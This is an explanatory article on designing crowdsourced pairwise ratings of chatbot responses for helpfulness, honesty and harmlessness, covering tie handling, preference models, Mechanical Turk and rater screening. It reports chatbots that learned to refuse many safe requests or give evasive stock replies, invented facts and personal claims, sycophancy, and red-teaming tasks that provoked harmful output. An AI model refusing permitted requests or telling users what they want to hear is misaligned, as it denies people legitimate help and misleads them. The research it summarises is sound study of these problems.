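# Crowdsourced human ratings of chatbot responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness: rater design, agreement and tie votes

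## What the ratings are and who has given them

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed messages. It uses a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a letter of complaint or advice about a sore knee, has no answer key, so developers ask people to judge the responses. Typically a person reads two responses to the same message side by side and picks the better one or calls a tie.

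A rater is a person who judges chatbot responses, and a crowdworker is a rater whom researchers hire through an open online marketplace. A prompt is the message a chatbot responds to. In a pairwise comparison, a rater judges two responses to the same prompt, and the rater's answer is a vote.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, proposed that an AI system counts as aligned with people if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They described each word in a few lines.

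A helpful response makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can. It asks for any missing details and ideally suggests a better approach if the request is ill-informed. An honest response gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, so that claims made with 80 per cent confidence are true 80 per cent of the time. It is also honest about the chatbot's own knowledge and abilities. A harmless response avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care where the advice could have serious consequences.

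Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" because they are simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what they wanted. They called all three at least somewhat subjective. What people consider harmful varies between cultures and depends on who is asking, when and where. They thought honesty was more objective, enough that some training for it might need no human input. In an appendix, they acknowledged that honesty could be folded into the other two, since people value it and a dishonest assistant would fail them, but they kept it for practical reasons. They also considered adding a fourth word, "handleable", for a system that responds to correction. A form with one question per criterion therefore follows a convenient division, with no underlying theory that the three qualities are independent.

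Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict. Instructions for a bomb would help the person who asks and harm others, and an honest answer may hurt the person who asked for it. Two raters who agree on every fact about a pair of responses can therefore disagree about which is better overall. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected votes on helpfulness and on harm as separate datasets.

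### Why researchers ask for comparisons

Raters can instead give each response a score, say from one to five. Some projects have used scores, including Google's early chatbot LaMDA. But one rater's four may be another's three. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where volunteers vote on chatbots, and explains that the site uses comparisons because it is hard to hold so many voters to the same grading standard. Volunteers can pick the better response without a standard for what each score means.

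There is some direct evidence that comparing is easier than scoring, but it comes from video clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. The contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair. Two long chatbot responses take longer than that to read, so the saving in effort may not carry over in full. *MENLO* (2025), a study of response quality in 47 languages, found a similar effect in language models, which scored responses much more reliably when they saw both than when they saw one alone.

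A comparison also doesn't show whether the preferred response was any good, since the better of two terrible responses still wins. Comparisons work less well when the two responses are similar. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early project in which paid raters compared text from language models, found that raters disagreed considerably even when they understood the task similarly and tried to be consistent. Pairs of similar outputs were a particular problem because they had no clear right answer. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that pairwise comparisons perform best when the outputs differ more than negligibly. Raters would probably want a tie option for close pairs.

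### One comparison, from prompt to recorded vote

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and a researcher obtains two responses, either from two different models or from one model run twice. Response A gives three steps: blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and use a detergent made for wool. Response B gives the same steps at twice the length, with a warning that an old stain may never come out completely and a false claim that the chatbot has saved several of its own jumpers this way.

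The form shows the two responses side by side without naming the models. Askell and colleagues randomised which model appeared in which position, in case raters favoured one side of the screen. They also displayed all text at the speed of the slowest model, so that raters could not identify a model by its speed. The rater reads both responses and answers "A", "B" or "tie" for each criterion.

| Criterion | Votes for A | Votes for B | Tie votes | Majority label |
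|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful | 3 | 1 | 1 | A |
| More honest | 2 | 1 | 2 | none |
| More harmless | 0 | 0 | 5 | tie |

A rater casts a decisive vote by naming one response as better on a criterion, and a tie vote by judging that neither is better. The table has seven decisive votes and eight tie votes, a tie rate of 53 per cent. The majority label is the answer that more than half the raters of a pair gave. Honesty has no majority label, because two raters noticed the false claim about imaginary jumpers and voted for A, one voted for B because it warned about old stains, and two chose a tie because they either missed the false claim or thought it too small to matter. All five raters chose a tie on harmlessness because neither response could hurt anyone.

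Researchers store each rating as a row with the prompt, the two responses, the criterion and the vote. They also have to decide how to record ties. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors answer that two clips were equally good or that they were unable to compare them. They gave a preferred clip a weight of 1, gave each clip a half if the two were rated equally good, and dropped pairs that the contractor was unable to compare. Bai and colleagues kept no ties, so an "equally good" judgment that counts in one study can be missing from another's data.

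### What the votes are used for

The first use is training. A developer cannot put a rater behind every response that a chatbot produces while it learns, so the developer trains a second model on the votes. This preference model, which many papers call a reward model, predicts which response people will prefer. It gives each response a number. If A gets the number a and B gets the number b, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

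exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If the preference model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73 per cent. This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952 and resembles the one behind Elo chess ratings. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' votes as closely as possible, and heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A tie stored as half a vote for each response pulls their scores together. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the preference model scores highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

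Researchers also use votes to compare finished models, usually by win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines it as the chance that raters prefer the model on each prompt, averaged over a chosen mix of prompts according to each prompt's weight in the mix. With two equally weighted prompts and chances of 0.9 and 0.6, the win rate is 0.75. This definition allows only decisive votes. When raters can also declare a tie, the win rate depends on how ties are counted and is hard to interpret unless that rule is stated. A model with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties has a win rate of 40 per cent of all votes, 67 per cent of decisive votes, or 60 per cent if each tie counts as half a win.

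How to interpret a near-even win rate also depends on who voted. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons between models of different sizes. Ratings rose steadily from the model with 197 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the one with 13 billion, then barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the plateau to the raters, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. They offered no separate test of this explanation, but it is plausible, and it means a near-even win rate can reflect hurried reading as well as equal quality.

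The remaining use is checking an AI judge, a language model that rates responses in place of a person. By 2024, as Chiang and colleagues noted, researchers were already using OpenAI's GPT-4 to approximate human judgement in popular chatbot tests such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. To test such a judge, a researcher gives it pairs of responses on which people have already voted and counts how often it gives the same answer. This method treats the human votes as correct, including any that are mistaken.

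### Mechanical Turk, Upwork and the public arenas

Askell and colleagues found their raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace Amazon launched in 2005, and Bai and colleagues got about 80 per cent of their data there. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, though The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) noted that this count was not recent.

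The customer, whom Amazon called a requester, posted small paid jobs known as Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* defined a HIT as a single, self-contained task, and one comparison of two responses fits that definition. The requester set the reward, often a few cents, and the number of workers to complete the same HIT, which is how a pair came to have five votes. A worker accepted the HIT, finished it before a timer ran out and submitted it. The requester then had 30 days to approve and pay for the work or reject it.

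Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* listed Amazon's additional fee as 20 per cent of the reward, or 40 per cent for HITs assigned to ten or more workers. At ten cents a vote, a thousand pairs with five raters each would have cost 500 dollars in rewards and 100 dollars in fees.

Amazon recorded how many of each worker's tasks (HITs) had been approved and what percentage of their submissions that was. Requesters could exclude workers who fell below a threshold or lived outside a chosen country. The percentage told them little about beginners, because any worker with fewer than 100 submissions showed 100 per cent, according to *Selecting eligible workers*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reported that workers worried a good deal about their approval rates. On questions of taste, that worry may have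 given raters some reason to guess which answer the requester wanted.

Amazon gave some workers "master" status, using statistical models that weighed approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work. Workers could not apply for it, and requesters who required it paid Amazon an extra 5 per cent of the reward. Both Anthropic studies recruited masters in the United States. According to *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Amazon no longer granted the status and a masters-only task excluded everyone who had joined after 2019, although Amazon's public description implied that good new workers could still earn it. If so, later studies that required masters drew on an ageing pool that new workers could not join.

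Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, made it easy for researchers to hire workers by the hour instead. Bai and colleagues used both platforms. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with the chatbot on Upwork, while workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster. This is roughly what one would expect, since a worker loses money by rereading a response when paid by the piece but not when paid by the hour. However, this was their impression from running the project, and they reported no controlled comparison.

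Public arenas rely on unpaid voters. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type any prompt they like, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The 2024 version also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count towards the rankings. Arena had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and more than 82 million by mid-2026, according to the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. However, the voters are self-selected and choose their own prompts, and the basic vote asks for an overall preference, so it doesn't show which response was more honest.

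Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and permanently closed the marketplace on 30 September (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). Companies also lost access to its workers through SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, two other Amazon services they had used to hire them to label data or review a model's output. Nobody can now repeat the early studies with raters from the same marketplace, and researchers who want paid votes have to recruit elsewhere, through firms such as Prolific.

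## Turning the three criteria into questions a rater can answer

A researcher must turn "helpful, honest and harmless" into a question before raters can vote on it. The researcher decides whether to ask about each criterion separately or only which response is better overall, and whether to define the words or leave their meaning to the rater. The instructions may also include a rule for pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is less harmful.

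### One overall question or several

The shortest form has a single question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. The instructions deliberately did not present more personal answers as better, because the study was partly meant to find out whether people like such answers.

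However, an overall vote does not record the rater's reason. A rater who votes for the shorter response about the wool jumper may prefer brevity or may have noticed the false claim in the longer one.

Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test set for AI judges, compared two responses on separate criteria, such as which one completed the user's request and which was more human-like, and then on overall quality. For each judgment they chose A, B or a tie and wrote a reason. Each pair took 12 minutes on average. At about 25 dollars an hour, that comes to five dollars a pair, against the few cents common on Mechanical Turk.

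Separate questions are only useful if raters keep them separate, and people who like a response tend to rate it higher on every question. *PADMÉ* (2026), which concerns AI agents that carry out tasks, instructs annotators to judge one named criterion and ignore everything else, even if the better conversation on that criterion failed at the task. Under the same rule, the reply "I don't know anything about wool" could be rated more honest than a useful response with one invented detail. Raters may find that result perverse unless someone has told them to expect it.

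### What Anthropic told its raters in 2022

Bai and colleagues collected votes during live conversations. A worker typed a message, read two responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything a chatbot could do in text and chose the "more helpful and honest" response, so they did not rate honesty separately. In the red-teaming task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The first batch of data had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

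The researchers wanted to test a training method, "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean", so they mostly let workers decide for themselves what the words meant.

Workers were asked which response was more harmful, so the dataset records the response they rejected as the more harmless one. Asking which was more harmless should give the same information about a single pair, but not over a conversation, because the chosen response shapes what comes next. Helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues had chosen this approach so that workers could fully trick and exploit the models. They came to believe that the design made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommended that others ask raters to choose the more beneficial response.

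Keeping the two tasks apart also spared workers from weighing help against harm, but the researchers still had to weigh them during training. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of vote did much worse than chance on the other, as one would expect when the two criteria conflict. Preference models trained on a mixture of both datasets did well on both.

Workers had more guidance on helpfulness than the researchers' remark about definitions suggests. A page of expanded instructions told them to consider whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, or to get the information needed to help later. The instructions called for concise answers to practical questions and said that a personal difficulty might call for sympathy. To handle conflicts between criteria, they also said that the chatbot should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests.

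Workers on the red-teaming task had instructions to make the chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things, but no comparable explanation of harm. Partway through the project, the researchers sent their roughly 30 regular workers more advanced suggestions, one of which was to ask for vital information and treat factual errors in the reply as harmful. After that, a false statement about medicine could count as unhelpful in one task and harmful in the other, and workers outside the group may never have seen the suggestion. Workers could therefore be answering somewhat different questions when they cast votes that carry the same label in the dataset.

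### Why honesty is the hardest criterion

Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were honest as well as helpful. The researchers did not expect workers to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses with dead links, which they could have detected by clicking on them.

In the expanded instructions, the researchers had explained that the chatbot had no internet access and often made up websites, and had asked workers to check specific claims. They also gave examples of responses to a question about introducing a dog to a cat. In one, the chatbot invented a statistic about households with several pets, and in another it claimed to have a son, Cody, who was an expert on the family farm, and passed on his advice. Workers still rewarded responses with dead links, so a written request to check facts was evidently not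 enough for workers paid mostly by the piece.

A rater can usually judge helpfulness from the prompt and the two responses, but judging truth may require facts that appear in none of them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 cases from people's conversations with chatbots. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book attributed to a real author. Users did not always notice the errors, and two picked the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. The sample is small, but it suggests that many everyday conversations give raters few factual claims to check when they answer an honesty question, and that in the rest the answer depends heavily on what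 the rater knows.

False responses can also make a better impression than true ones. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers made a model's responses more or less assertive and asked crowdworkers to look for errors. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more when the response was more assertive. The less assertive version of the model also refused far more requests (24 per cent, up from 3.5 per cent), so the two sets of responses differed in more than tone. However, the pattern also held when the researchers measured assertiveness by raters' scores.

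Preference models can learn the same weakness. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of responses that researchers had written to illustrate the three criteria. It strongly preferred the worse response in three pairs, and in all three the better response admitted ignorance while the worse one was polished and misleading. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work. One response apologised for not knowing and suggested Google. The model favoured the other, which described a search that the chatbot could not have made and gave the wrong number of electors. The model had been trained only on text written by models, so a response written by a person may have been unusually hard for it to judge.

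Raters cannot judge every part of honesty from a response. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, point out that researchers often conflate honesty with truthfulness. A response is truthful if its claims are true. To be honest in the sense that Askell and colleagues proposed, it must also express the right amount of doubt, and a rater who sees only the words cannot tell how sure the model was. Nor can a rater check this by comparing a single pair of responses, because a chatbot that correctly claims to be 80 per cent sure will still be wrong about one time in five.

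A lay rater can still judge one part of honesty quite well: a chatbot's claims about itself. Anyone who knows that a chatbot has no son and owns no jumpers can spot a claim to the contrary without research. Checking claims about the world takes time, sources or expertise, and researchers have to decide whether to pay for them. The *PRIMEAPE* annotators checked facts when they needed to. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which studied chatbots' habit of telling users what they want to hear, showed crowdworkers responses to 266 common misconceptions, asked which was better, and told them not to check outside sources. These votes show which response convinces a reader, which suits a study of flattery, but it would be a mistake to treat them as judgments of honesty.

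Bai and colleagues thought other techniques might teach honesty more efficiently than human votes. But their larger models became somewhat more truthful on a standard test after training on the votes. The researchers attributed this to the instruction about lying.

### How one instruction may have moved the scores

Bai and colleagues trained a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, but it often dodged sensitive questions with a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". Such replies are harmless, and workers had rewarded them.

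Later in 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes how to train a chatbot to follow a short list of written principles, using a language model instead of people for the harmlessness votes. People still compared the finished chatbots, and the researchers told them to choose the more nuanced, open and thoughtful response over the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless. Raters in the earlier study had received no such instruction.

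With the new instruction, the gap in harmlessness scores was much smaller between chatbots trained only on helpfulness votes and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness votes. The researchers suspected that the instruction had lowered the scores of evasive chatbots and raised the scores of those trained only for helpfulness. The chatbots trained on both sets of votes also lost harmlessness points late in training. The researchers thought this was because these chatbots were growing more evasive and raters were now penalising evasiveness.

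Nobody can say how much of the shift came from the instruction alone, because the researchers had also changed the models and their training, and had switched from Mechanical Turk and Upwork to workers from another company, Surge AI. The direction is still what one would expect, since a flat refusal can beat a careful explanation that carries the slightest risk under the earlier wording, but loses to any explanation that is about as safe under the later one. Harmlessness scores from the two studies therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

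The new instruction applied only to the comparison tests. The researchers had trained the older type of chatbot on earlier votes from raters who rewarded evasion, but they tested it with raters who had been told to penalise evasion.

### What an audit found, and the case for leaving it to raters

Anthropic released the votes from the 2022 study as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which other researchers have used to train more than 200 models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examines how the dataset's workers understood harm. It sorts the red-teaming prompts into ten groups, including racist language, theft, privacy, drugs, violence and harmful pranks. The workers' ideas of harm varied widely. Some wrote about bestiality and violent crime, while one asked what the chatbot would spell with alphabet soup. The dataset has no labels for severity, so a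 preference model gives votes on mild and severe prompts equal weight.

The auditors then read about 4,200 of the responses that the dataset records as the more harmless of a pair.

| Auditors' verdict on the "more harmless" response | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question | 44.5% |
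| Harmful: answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

Workers compared two responses, often from a model they had just provoked, and when both were harmful, the less harmful one still went into the data as the better example. The high share of harmful responses therefore does not mean that workers voted badly. The researchers who ran the audit acknowledge a weakness in it. They read the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation, to answer a question on which they expected people to differ.

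Chehbouni and colleagues also trained small, older models on the data. A version of GPT-2 trained only on the helpfulness votes refused almost no safe requests. When the harmlessness votes were added, it refused 34 per cent of safe requests and 61 per cent of unsafe ones. A fifth of its outputs contained the word "sorry", often in replies saying that it did not understand the question. The auditors thought it had probably learned this from the many failed responses that raters had chosen over the alternative.

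Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticise leaving the criteria undefined. Askell and colleagues had written that whoever deploys an AI system must take responsibility for how they define alignment, and the critics argue that handing the definition to crowdworkers evades that responsibility. They also doubt that undefined criteria reveal what workers value, because people who depend on such jobs have reason to submit the ratings they think an American employer wants.

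There is a reasonable case for not defining the criteria strictly. Bai and colleagues expected human votes to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. A definition covers only what its writer thought of, and a rater who follows it closely may ignore a problem that anyone else would notice. The researchers also hoped that a large, varied set of votes would be worth as much as a smaller set that they had checked more carefully. The results partly support this approach. On the researchers' own test pairs for the three criteria, the preference model picked the better response 86 per cent of the time, while people averaged 75 per cent in another group's test. Workers without a strict definition had evidently passed on much of what the researchers meant, although workers and researchers agreed on only about 63 per cent of individual pairs.

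The critics' argument also partly supports leaving the criteria open. They argue that no single set of values is both detailed and acceptable to everyone, and that would also be true of a definition written by one company. Undefined criteria work well for finding out what a group of people prefer, provided that the researcher describes the group and reports the votes as its preferences. To measure a particular property, such as whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests without dodging safe ones, researchers need to tell raters what counts and probably need to let them say that both responses are harmful.

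### When the criteria point in different directions

Separate questions give the researcher several answers, but the researcher often needs a single winner. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use a small example to show why the answers may not determine one. Someone asks how to get to campus. Response A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Response B is shorter and recommends one way. Each response meets two of four criteria. If A's two criteria are weighted at 35 per cent each and B's at 15 per cent each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin, and the four criteria give no basis for choosing between the two weightings.

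A cautious rule that needs no weights is that a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If a rater finds the short jumper response more helpful, more honest and equally harmless, it wins. Neither response wins if the rater finds the long one more helpful for its warning about old stains, but less honest.

Pan and colleagues applied this rule to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons. Four people rated each pair for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall verdict. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four were ordinary crowdworkers and two had a graduate degree in a relevant field. Pan and colleagues studied 4,847 ratings by 80 people who had rated enough pairs. The rule produced a winner in about 70 per cent of these ratings. That share rose to 93 per cent among ratings with a decisive overall verdict, so these raters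 seldom had to trade one criterion against another to reach one.

The researchers next checked how often the rule's winner contradicted the rater's overall verdict. They applied the rule first to the rater's own scores on the three criteria, then to the average scores of the other three people who had rated the same pair. Both methods produced a winner for 2,707 decisive ratings. Among these, the winner contradicted the verdict 16 times (0.6 per cent) when based on the rater's own scores and 780 times (28.8 per cent) when based on the other raters' scores.

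Averaging three people's scores might have caused the gap by obscuring their individual opinions. To check, the researchers repeated the test with one other rater's scores, on the 2,175 ratings where all three methods named a winner.

| Whose criterion scores decided the winner | Contradicted the rater's overall verdict | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 12 | 0.6% |
| One other rater's | 651 | 29.9% |
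| The average of the three other raters | 590 | 27.1% |

One other person's scores did about as badly as the average of three, so averaging did not cause the gap. People who rate the same pair judge it differently. Much of the gap would probably remain without any criteria, since two people can also disagree about the overall winner. The 0.6 per cent could mean either that raters weigh up the criteria and reach a consistent verdict or that they pick a favourite first and then fill in the other answers to match, since both would produce the same votes.

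Weights can settle some of the pairs that the cautious rule leaves open, but less reliably. On HUMAINE, a dataset with four criteria and an overall winner, Pan and colleagues let each criterion carry between 20 and 40 per cent of the weight and named a winner only if every permitted weighting agreed. In practice, this let three criteria outvote one. It settled another 2.5 per cent of all comparisons, and the added winners contradicted the overall verdict 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for the cautious rule. In MultiPref, they estimated each person's weights from up to four earlier choices between conflicting criteria, and 16 of the 106 added winners that they could check were wrong.

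A researcher who wants an overall winner should therefore ask raters to choose one, which adds a single question to the form. If that is impossible, it is safer to combine each rater's answers across the criteria before counting votes. Suppose one rater prefers B only on helpfulness, another prefers B only on honesty, and a third calls a tie on everything. The majority label on every criterion is a tie, so the pair appears to have no winner, although B wins two votes to none if each rater's answers are combined first.

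## Recruiting, screening and paying raters

Once the questions are written, a researcher needs people who will read both responses properly before voting. The researcher usually chooses a platform, decides who may apply, tests the applicants, runs a trial batch, sets the pay, and then monitors the votes and removes the bad ones.

### Choosing a platform

Now that Amazon has closed Mechanical Turk, researchers can hire raters through Upwork or Prolific, a marketplace aimed mainly at academic studies. CloudResearch helps researchers find reliable participants, and annotation firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI find raters for clients.

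The choice of platform can matter more than anything the researcher does afterwards. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025 and looked for people who had written their answers with a chatbot. They flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once per open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. These rules flagged 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific and 84 per cent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group, and nobody in the Prolific group, had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. The researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot, but errors in their rules are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

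Researchers cannot control who votes on a volunteer arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena's voters as a large and changing public. A model's results could therefore shift over several months because the voters changed, even if the model stayed the same.

### Deciding who may apply

Bai and colleagues tried opening their task to Mechanical Turk workers in general, including those abroad, and thought from spot-checks that the quality was considerably lower. They made no systematic comparison.

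Filters by country, experience and approval rate are easy to apply but let many inattentive workers through. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) sought Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries of documents, and admitted only people in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent. Of the first 200, 62 failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Xu and Malkin had also required an approval rate above 98 per cent on both platforms. Some earlier customers had probably approved these workers' tasks without reading them closely.

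### Choosing raters by their writing or by a test

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a large study in 2022 that relied on a small group of regular raters, but they chose the raters differently.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the chatbot would also be good judges of its responses. They began with American workers who held Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification and picked out the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80 per cent of the data. They read these workers' conversations and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They vetted freelancers from Upwork in a similar way and eventually had about 30 regulars. They discussed difficult cases with these regulars on Slack every day.

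The researchers had tried more conventional checks. One is to label a small set of examples themselves, mix these "gold" examples into everyone's work, and see which raters give the same answers. Another is to have several people rate the same items and compare the results. Neither method suited open conversations, in which each worker wrote different prompts and the models kept changing. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because their pairs were harder to judge. Filtering by agreement would have penalised them for raising those subjects.

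OpenAI used a test. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates did four things:

- They marked which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political.
- They ranked several responses to the same prompt.
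- They wrote their own responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven.
- They said for which topics and cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers wanted about 75 per cent agreement with their own answers on the first two tasks and an average of six out of seven on the third, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and used judgment to make the final choice. They included the last question because they wanted a team that could recognise offence to many groups, but they could not legally hire by demographic characteristics.

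| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular raters | About 30 | About 40 |
| Hired through | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Upwork and Scale AI |
| Chosen for | Quality and variety of writing | Results on a four-part test |
| Reported agreement | About 63%, between raters and researchers | About 73%, between raters |

The two agreement figures measure different things on different prompts, so they don't show that OpenAI chose better raters. Anthropic's method was quick and rewarded people who gave the chatbot interesting work, but it never tested the judgment they were paid for. OpenAI tested judgment directly, but it compared candidates' answers with the researchers' own, so a sensible person with different taste could fail.

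It is also unclear whether the test made OpenAI's raters more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second, unscreened group from the same suppliers, and its members agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time, slightly more than the screened group. The screening was meant to find people who noticed harmful content. Such people may disagree more often about borderline cases, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

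Both designs depend on a few people's taste. If 20 people also cast 80 per cent of the votes in Anthropic's first batch of about 86,000 comparisons, they cast about 3,400 each on average. A single rater who likes long answers, or dislikes jokes, could then noticeably affect a preference model. Neither group resembled the public. None of the 28 regular Anthropic workers who answered a survey was over 54. Of the 19 OpenAI contractors who answered one, three-quarters were under 35, and more came from the Philippines or Bangladesh than from the United States.

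OpenAI checked how far its results depended on particular raters. It divided the raters into five groups, trained preference models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the votes of raters from the training groups 72.4 per cent of the time and those of new raters 69.6 per cent. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. The models therefore learned mostly preferences that these contractors shared. These results can't show whether people outside that pool would agree. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had trained the model on the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves.

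### Testing applicants and running a trial batch

Zhang and colleagues published the pass rate at every stage of their screening. In the qualification test, workers read definitions and examples, explained the instructions in their own words and judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary appeared in the original document. Workers whose answers differed from the researchers' at most once could go on to a trial batch of ten tasks, which took about an hour. In each task, they rated how well each of four summaries captured the important points.

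| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Met the basic filters and took the test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Started the trial batch | 19 |
| Finished the trial batch | 12 |

The researchers then offered these 12 people a new job, rating how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight finished all 30 tasks within a week. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had met only the basic filters. Some of that gap may come from practice, since the 276 workers completed only about two tasks each.

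Cleaning up the unscreened ratings afterwards worked less well. Dropping workers who worked too fast or finished fewer than three tasks barely changed agreement. A statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of answers raised agreement to 0.380, but discarded four-fifths of the workers. With a stricter threshold, agreement reached 0.754, but 12 of the 30 tasks had no ratings left.

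The screened workers agreed closely with one another, but on a sample of 50 questions their scores had almost no correlation with those of experts (0.03). The sample was too small to rule out a fairly strong correlation in either direction. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts'. Raters can agree and still be wrong if they all misread an instruction in the same way or use the same shortcut. Anyone who adapts this procedure for chatbot responses should therefore include some pairs with a known answer, such as a pair in which one response has a factual error that the researcher has confirmed.

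A trial batch also needs to run on the real platform. Xu and Malkin first tried their survey on 88 student volunteers, but the students did not behave like paid online participants, who often browsed other websites during the survey. A trial can also reveal bad instructions. OpenAI's researchers kept revising theirs when they proved confusing or inconsistent, and it is better to do this before collecting thousands of votes.

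### Pay, consent and upsetting material

The trial batch shows how long a comparison takes, which the researcher needs to know to set a fair price. At 15 dollars an hour, the rate Xu and Malkin paid in 2025, a rater should earn one dollar for a four-minute comparison. The time should include reading the instructions and any fact-checking the form requires.

Bai and colleagues tried to pay well above California's minimum wage. They raised the pay per task when workers told them that one type of model was slow to respond, and they often paid bonuses to workers who had technical problems.

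Screening can hide a lot of badly paid work. Zhang and colleagues spent $514 to find their 12 workers, or about $43 each. By their figures, they paid $2 an hour for the qualification test and $7.50 an hour for the trial batch. The 174 people who did not qualify for the trial batch earned $1 for about half an hour of work. They wrote that all their experiments met fair-wage standards, which is hard to reconcile with $2 an hour. Researchers who screen many people to find a few should budget to pay all of them properly.

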